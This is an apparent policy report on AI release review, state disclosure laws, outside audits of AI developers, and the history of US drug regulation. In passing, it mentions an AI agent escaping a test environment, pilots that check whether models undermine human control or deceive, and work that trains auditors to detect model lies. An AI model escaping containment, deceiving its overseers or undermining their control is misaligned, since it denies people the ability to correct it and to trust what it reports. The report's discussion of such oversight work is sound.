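The American AI Security Act would make government testing before release compulsory in the United States. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a Republican. It would keep the NSA's central role and the 30-day period from the June executive order, but developers could no longer decline to take part.

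Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered" models with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency could extend its 30-day review once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

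The developer could then generally deploy the model only after implementing the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA recommended better safeguards for Corvid, the developer would have to build them or keep Corvid off the market. Published accounts of the bill mention no failing score and no way to contest a recommendation, so the NSA would have wide discretion over what to ask for.

The NSA's discretion would end at the deadline. Suppose the developer hands over Corvid on 1 March. The NSA would have until 31 March, or until 30 April if it extends the review. If the government has not finished by then, the developer may release Corvid, even if the reviewers have started to find problems. Congress chose a similar default for new drugs in 1938.

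The deadline would protect developers from an open-ended wait like the one OpenAI faced with GPT-5.6. It would also put pressure on the NSA, because an unfinished review has no effect but a recommendation issued on day 59 binds the developer. If the NSA is running out of time, it therefore has a reason to recommend broad restrictions and work out later whether they were necessary.

The NSA could have a heavy workload, because substantial modifications would need a review too. Anthropic and OpenAI together launched at least five models between 1 and 22 September 2026. If five of these had been covered models, each with a 30-day review before release, the NSA would have been reviewing all five at once in late August. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. His concern about capacity also applies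 to the NSA, and if the agency fell behind, the bill would allow models to be released untested.

A review before release would also miss some problems. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the bypass in Claude Fable 5 only after the model launched. Another bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would address this by authorizing the Department of Homeland Security to order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to do so, as Politico reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). With only the NSA review, the government would still need something like the June export order to deal with a flaw discovered later.

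House leaders referred Gottheimer's bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and neither appears to have voted on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely. A Senate bill from December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, also lapsed at the end of a Congress. According to AGORA's summary, it would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models. Gottheimer's bill has a better chance of being revived because the June order has already given the NSA much of the same work, and some developers have now been through government testing.

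### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the decision to release a model with its developer. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (roughly, risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage). When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

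SB 53 gives a company's own threshold some legal force, because a large developer must comply with the framework it has published. Suppose Corvid's developer has promised not to release any model that scores above 60. If it releases Corvid at 62, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer had set its ceiling at 70, the same release would be lawful. The developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

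A developer that wants flexibility can therefore write a vague framework, or keep its stricter promises in a separate voluntary policy, where breaking them would not necessarily violate SB 53. The maximum penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue, which may care more about publicity and the risk of a lawsuit over misleading statements.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the Californian and European incident rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report on their own. A developer might not have to report an agent that escapes from a test environment without hurting anyone, although such an escape is useful evidence about whether the developer's controls work.

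The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, went further by prohibiting a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have made the first decision, without needing prior approval, but a bad test result could have become evidence in court that it should have held the model back. The prohibition would also have given the developer a reason to avoid tests whose results might later be used against it, unless the law's separate testing duties were strict enough to prevent that.

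Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced much of it with language modelled on SB 53. The amendments removed the ban, which would have made some releases illegal. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so New York will have a regulator that receives more information.

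Both laws leave open how much risk is acceptable and who decides when a developer and its critics disagree. If Corvid's published report shows a score of 62, neither state can take Corvid off the market merely because that score is too high. Some other states have moved towards requiring outside audits, but Congress may override state rules before they have much effect. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law with its own requirements for the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the draft with the state laws.

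### How often governments rely on self-assessment

Most governments that have written rules on AI evaluation let organisations assess themselves. Schwab and colleagues reviewed laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills up to 30 July 2026 from 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI or checking claims about it. Ninety of these, about two-thirds, provide for self-assessment. Thirty allow or require an independent assessor, and some offer a choice between the two.

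Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law, and only two of those, the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills with similar duties but have not passed them. The Chilean bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and two local experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

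Most provisions also specify no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. Safety testing is the most commonly named method, appearing in 21 provisions. Tests of how much a model adds to what its user could already do appear only twice, although they would have helped most in the dispute over Fable 5.

Governments have been quicker to set up testing institutes than to give them powers. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. The others can publish a result or report it to a minister but cannot make a developer change a model. Fewer than a quarter of the rules on assessing systemic risk require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority, so the information often stays with the company.

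These figures count provisions, and a provision is usually one section of a document, so a long guideline counts for more than a short statute. The sample leaves out China and the United States, and it excludes all defence and national security rules, a category that includes the American proposals. The survey also takes much of its framework from the EU AI Act, which favours the EU in any comparison, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge.

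A rule's legal status also does not show how people treat it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", though it is formally voluntary. Japan also sets testing requirements for generative AI that the government buys, including checks before release and after a major update. A developer that wants those contracts must meet them, although no Japanese law obliges it to test a model for anyone else.

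## Outside auditors and what their findings can stop

Most laws leave AI developers to assess themselves, but in September 2026 six leading American technology companies promised to let outsiders check their work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to give independent researchers desks in their offices. The published terms give these outsiders no power to hold back a model, so a bad finding can stop a release only if someone else acts on it.

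### What an audit covers

An auditor who examines one product can be right about it and still misjudge the company. Suppose an auditor confirms that the public version of Corvid refuses hacking requests. The developer may use another version internally that refuses nothing, or loosen a filter the week after the audit. It may give Corvid tools that let the model carry out a forbidden task through a series of harmless-looking steps. A thief may be able to copy the model and run it without filters. Brundage and colleagues call such misjudgments abstraction errors and argue that auditors should examine the whole company to avoid them.

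The auditors would examine models and safeguards, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Records of hardware use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Launch checklists, records of who approved a release, and interviews with staff help show whether the company follows its written rules when a deadline is close. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

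Government testers already struggle to test safeguards that change late. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5 before launch, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### What an audit opinion asserts

Auditors can claim only what they had the time and access to establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell a three-week test from years of oversight.

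| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Practice may differ from the documents, and the company may be hiding something |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal safety documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release gate | Problems may lie in areas the auditor did not sample |
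| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Someone may have compromised the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | The company may have found a completely new way to evade detection |

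At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the highest level in practice as of January 2026, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

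AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor could report that a company had followed its own release gate, so a company with a lax gate can still get a favourable opinion. Auditors working at AAL-2 could have repeated a sample of OpenAI's tests on GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that the right people approved the launch. They would have had much more trouble establishing whether refusing 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests was enough, because OpenAI had published no pass mark.

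Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, contributed to the proposal. They know the work well, but their employers would benefit from greater demand for it.

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether other resources could make up for limited access. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model's inner workings it could access.

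In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple decision-making model treated two groups of people. More questions and a larger auditing network improved the estimate more than access to the model's internals did. In the second, the auditor tried to detect a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, and access to the internals was decisive. In the third, the auditor looked for lies told by four large language models. Going from no internal access to some helped a great deal, while more data and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did.

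A company that won't reveal a model's internals could therefore sometimes compensate by allowing more queries. This works poorly when the auditor suspects the company itself of cheating. The first two tasks used small models the researchers had built, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a commercial system. None of the tasks involved checking whether a company followed its release rules, which an auditor has to establish from documents and interviews.

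The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, as Goyal and colleagues describe. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. More computing power might have helped them search the records, but it would not have let them query the model.

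### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

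The companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December with members of the administration's AI task force. CNA (2026) reported that by 31 December 2026 they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. CNA mentioned no penalty for missing a date.

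The order of these dates limits what the first audits can establish. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. A committee that meets in late January could probably review only a limited assessment, since an AAL-2 audit takes months. The published dates also leave open what a committee must do if the auditor finds that a control has failed. The committee could recommend delaying a model, but the company could launch it anyway without breaking any of the promises described in the reports.

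The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress merely copied the steps into a statute, companies would have to hire auditors but could still release a model after a bad report. For an audit to block a release, Congress would also have to define which findings are unacceptable and forbid release until the company had dealt with them.

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord contains none of these, but it gives directors a specific job, and a director who has received a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance.

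### METR's place inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies have outside evaluators work in their offices with roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators can watch a model develop and ask staff about it, whereas an ordinary tester typically sees a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

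On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

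These are much better terms than METR had a few months earlier. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

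Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

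Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the working arrangements, but bank inspectors report to an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR reports to the public and to Anthropic, which can end the arrangement.

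METR's findings can also come after the decisions they concern. In its written reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR assesses whether the evidence supports the company's main claims. Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that the public cannot see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Two reviews of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. By then Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release but published its summary on launch day.

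### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

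Apollo has the longest of the announced pilots, with six people working for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how the team will investigate whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. The team will look for such behaviour in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and will examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or exposes intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because the data look bad. OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

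Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

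Transluce's report could lead that committee to stop a release. The committee has the power to do so under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests routinely miss deception, the committee would have evidence to justify using that power. But it has no duty to act on Transluce's findings, and the public might never learn about a problem in an internal model.

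METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A separate assessment of the company's monitors is still to be settled. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues would call such work assurance (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). They distinguish assurance from audit because assurance helps developers improve a system throughout its development. Their method has had only early trials, on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool. The distinction matters because Goodfire would be judging its own advice if it later audited models it had helped to repair.

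Critics say these pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

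A more basic gap, which thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An auditor would have to check this to confirm that the company had respected its release gate. OpenAI and Transluce plan to come closer to such a check in early 2027, with a second assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

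On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo is free to explain such limits in public. In a financial audit, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and investors treat that as a warning. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. At present an inconclusive report brings OpenAI some bad publicity, while a damaging one might give its board grounds to stop a launch, so a company that fears a stopped launch has a reason to prefer an inconclusive report.

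### How an audit can gain force without a veto

Auditors can influence deployment without a veto if a bad report makes it harder for the developer to raise money, win contracts or defend itself in court. Some of these pressures already exist, but most of those specific to AI audits have only been proposed.

| Route | How a bad audit could affect a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
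| Board duties | Directors receive the finding and can delay the model | OpenAI's committee exists; the accord's committees are due to meet by the end of January |
| Legal protection | The developer loses a defence against lawsuits that a good audit would have given it | Part of California's SB 813 as introduced |
| Insurance | The insurer raises its price or refuses to cover the model | Proposal |
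| Procurement | Government departments cannot buy the model | Proposal for full audits; Japan already sets testing requirements for its own purchases |

Directors have some legal reason to take a bad audit seriously. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignore warning signs of serious legal violations. Such suits rarely succeed, and an AI model can be dangerous without being illegal. A written finding that the company is breaking a safety law would be much harder to ignore than a general warning about risk.

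California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, offered AI developers a defence against certain lawsuits over injury or damage if private bodies certified their models. Developers could still release uncertified models, but without that defence. The offer is worth most to companies that expect to be sued, and it could protect careless developers if the certifying bodies compete for clients by being lenient.

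The version of AB 1405 that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in California in the same year would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also collect complaints about their conduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 does require the largest developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance. The two approaches depend on each other, because requiring developers to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one.

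Insurers could scrutinize audits closely because they would pay for a mistake. They have asked governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer quickly, and to buy advanced AI only from companies with explicit cover for AI-related risks. An insurer might then refuse cover until an auditor had examined the model, and a developer that launched anyway would lose the government contract. Nobody has much data on how often advanced models cause large losses, so insurers may charge too much, or rely on an audit only because they have nothing better.

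### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Anthropic chose and pays Accenture, much as companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what happens when clients lose control over choosing and paying their auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

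The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated about a fifth of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement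 did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot establish how much random assignment would achieve without the higher scrutiny or the different pay.

Random assignment is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors who could take the same measurements. Six companies signed the White House accord, and the evaluators who could audit them are few and specialised, so SecureBio cannot easily replace Apollo in an investigation of deceptive models. With so few firms on each side, an auditor assigned to OpenAI this year would probably expect to work with it again, and might want to stay on good terms.

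Auditors could be paid centrally even in a small market. The six companies could pay into a fund, and an independent body could use it to hire the auditors. Philanthropists already provide some independent funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. But both still need OpenAI's permission to see its models. A fund would not change that unless the company also had to admit whichever auditor it was assigned, as the plants in Gujarat did.

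Repeat checks are easier with few clients, because a central body could re-examine every audit instead of one in five. But they are harder for AI models than for chimneys, because a second evaluator may get a different result if the model has changed or if that evaluator is better at drawing out its abilities. Repeat checks would work best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether the model on sale has the safeguards the auditor examined.

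Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could organise both the fund and the re-checks. If the results from Gujarat carry over, it would make reports more honest, but that might not make the models safer. The plants in Gujarat had reason to cut pollution because the regulator that received the reports could shut them down, and the plants most at risk of closure made the largest cuts. By contrast, the companies that signed the accord will send their audit reports to committees of their own directors.

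## US drug regulation: from testing products to approving them

The pollution regulator in Gujarat could close a plant that was already running. The laboratory that became the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began with a similar power over medicines already on sale. Congress extended that power in 1938 and again in 1962. After the 1962 change, no company could sell a new drug without the agency's approval.

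### Testing goods already on sale

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade. Chemists at the Bureau of Chemistry, part of the Department of Agriculture, examined samples. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard 1973) explains that a drug was adulterated if it fell short of the official standard for its name and the label did not disclose this, and misbranded if the label misstated the contents or failed to list alcohol or certain narcotics in the drug. If the chemists found a violation, the government could seize the goods and ask a court to condemn them.

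The chemists could not act against a drug just because it was dangerous. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill that eventually replaced the 1906 Act, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that even a lethal drug was legal if it was as strong as claimed and accurately labeled.

Useless drugs were almost as hard to stop. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the labelling rules covered claims about what a drug contained but not claims about what it could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning curative claims that were both false and fraudulent, so the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. The government spent ten years and $75,000 removing a tuberculosis claim from the label of a product that had started out as a horse liniment, and the maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, was acquitted.

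### The elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

By 1937 the Bureau's regulatory staff had become the FDA. That summer the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and then shipped 240 gallons of it. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

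The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 gallons. It could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

Senator Royal Copeland, who had been trying to replace the 1906 Act since 1933, then introduced a separate bill on new drugs. It required a company to obtain an official finding that a drug was "not unsafe for use" before selling it, unless experts generally recognised the drug as safe. The Senate passed the bill without debate in May 1938. But Congress enacted a version from the House, which let companies start selling a drug without such a finding if the government did not object in time.

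Under the 1938 Act, a company had to submit its safety tests, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect after 60 days unless the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, refused it after a hearing. The Secretary could extend the period to 180 days. If the period ended without a refusal, the company could start selling the drug, even if the FDA's reviewers had not finished reading the file.

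The Secretary could refuse a drug because of inadequate tests or too little information, without proving that it was dangerous. The company therefore already had to prove safety, but only if the government objected before the deadline. The company could appeal a refusal to a federal court, which had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

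Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe malformations in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. When reports of the malformations arrived, the FDA had not approved the drug, and its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had repeatedly asked the American applicant for more evidence. The Cato Institute (2024) stresses that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide either and might eventually have approved it. Even so, the review under the 1938 Act kept the drug out of American pharmacies.

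American patients still received thalidomide, because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for experimental use with very little supervision. According to an FDA survey that Lehnhard cites, 3,879 women of child-bearing age received the drug this way, and nine of them gave birth to a malformed child.

Congress responded with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which prohibited the sale of any new drug without current FDA approval. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. If it missed that deadline, the drug stayed off the market.

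Companies also had to show that a new drug worked. The law required "substantial evidence", defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including tests on patients. The results had to allow such experts to conclude fairly that the drug would do what its label claimed. The law also let the government demand animal test results before a company tried a drug on people, and required investigators to get patients' consent, with some exceptions.

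| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show before sale | Nothing | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and effective |
| If the agency does nothing | The company may sell the drug | The company may sell it after 60 days, or after 180 if the government extends the review | The company may not sell it |
| What the government needs to remove a drug | Proof that it is adulterated or misbranded | Evidence that it is unsafe, or an untrue statement in the application | Among other grounds, new evidence that leaves its safety or effectiveness unproven |

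Under the 1938 Act, the FDA lost its chance to object to a new drug if it reviewed the drug too slowly. After 1962, the FDA could keep a drug off the market without reaching a decision, so the company lost sales when a review was slow. This change gave the FDA control over every new drug, including those it had not finished reviewing.

### What caused the changes

Many scholars explain laws like these by the disasters that came before them. In this account, a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry forces politicians to act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter wrote with Gisela Sin, calls this explanation a commonplace. The FDA's own history, *Part II*, explains the 1938 Act this way.

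Cavers, who watched the bill's progress, remembered little public interest in it. The press reported the poisonings, but the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, and that was because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers thought newspapers had neglected the bill partly because they feared losing advertising. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. If Cavers is right that the public took little interest, the deaths influenced Congress mostly without a public campaign for the law.

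The deaths changed what the law required. Cavers thought Congress would have passed some new law anyway, but none of the earlier bills had required a safety check before sale, and he doubted they would have prevented the poisonings. In 1935, two years before the elixir, the Senate had even voted 44 to 29 to weaken the FDA's existing powers by limiting it to a single seizure of a misbranded product unless the product was imminently dangerous.

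FDA officials already knew what they wanted from a new law. They and the department's lawyers had written most of the 1933 bill. Because they could not spend public money on lobbying, they put together an exhibition of dangerous and useless products that were legal to sell, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". After the elixir deaths, officials argued for a "governmental licensing system" for new drugs, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's history of the agency. Cavers did not think Congress would have accepted licensing in 1933, but the disaster made a stronger law possible.

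In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that the FDA's power came mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance, which also limited what it could do. Jotwell's review of the book explains that drug disasters helped pass the laws and build that reputation. For example, the FDA showed its competence by recovering the elixir, while its commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained that the law had left him only a "technical and trivial charge". But the effects of reputation are hard to separate from those of legal power, because an agency with more power has more opportunities to impress people.

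Expert staff and a licensing law do not always lead to wider control, because an agency may avoid responsibility for products it cannot properly control. The Public Health Service licensed vaccines and similar products under a 1902 law, but *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (Coleman, 2017) found that the Service generally interpreted the law narrowly because of gaps in its authority to refuse licences.

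In 1962 the draft law had much less to do with the disaster, which involved the drug thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he wanted lower prices. He complained, among other things, that companies charged high prices for new drugs that worked no better than old ones. Congress removed most of his pricing proposals but kept the requirement to prove effectiveness. According to an introduction to an oral history published by the FDA, there would probably have been no law without thalidomide. Yet the drug's danger was a question of safety, which the FDA already had to assess. Only the new controls on experimental drugs dealt directly with how thalidomide had reached American women.

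The FDA had also begun to judge effectiveness before the law required it. Its commissioner, George Larrick, told Congress in 1964 that since 1938 the agency had considered whether some drugs for grave diseases worked when deciding whether they were safe. Many of these drugs were so dangerous that only a large benefit could justify their use. Larrick spoke after the new law had passed and had an interest in presenting it as a continuation of existing practice. His reasoning is still sound, because severe nausea may be an acceptable side effect of a cancer drug but not of a cold remedy.

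The evidence that practice came first is firmer for penicillin. In 1943 the War Production Board asked the FDA to test every batch meant for the armed forces. In 1945, shortly before penicillin became available to civilians, Congress required the agency to test and certify civilian batches too. The requirement outlasted the war, as Higgs's ratchet would predict, and by 1962 it covered all antibiotics for human use.

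Not every extension of the FDA's power followed a disaster. In 1960 Congress required manufacturers to prove that the colourings they added to food, drugs and cosmetics were safe. Until then, except in the case of coal-tar dyes, the government had generally had to prove that a colouring was unsafe. The main influence on Congress's approach to chemicals in food was a long House committee investigation, which had recommended that manufacturers test them before use.

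Economists have also proposed that established companies may want regulation because it keeps new competitors out, as the economic historian Marc Law explains in his overview of food and drug regulation. The 1938 Act fits this theory poorly. Cavers reports that some manufacturers stood to gain from higher standards, but that their fear of new burdens outweighed this benefit, and that the affected industries mostly fought the bill.

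### The cost of approval

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law harmed consumers on balance. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 each year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that they want a certain total number of formulas on the market, N*, which depends on recent prescription sales and spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between that number and the number they have already introduced, N:

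new drugs in year t = k × (N* in year t − N in year t−1)

Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated k at about 0.67. If companies wanted 60 more formulas than they had, they would introduce about 40 in the next year. With market figures for later years, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

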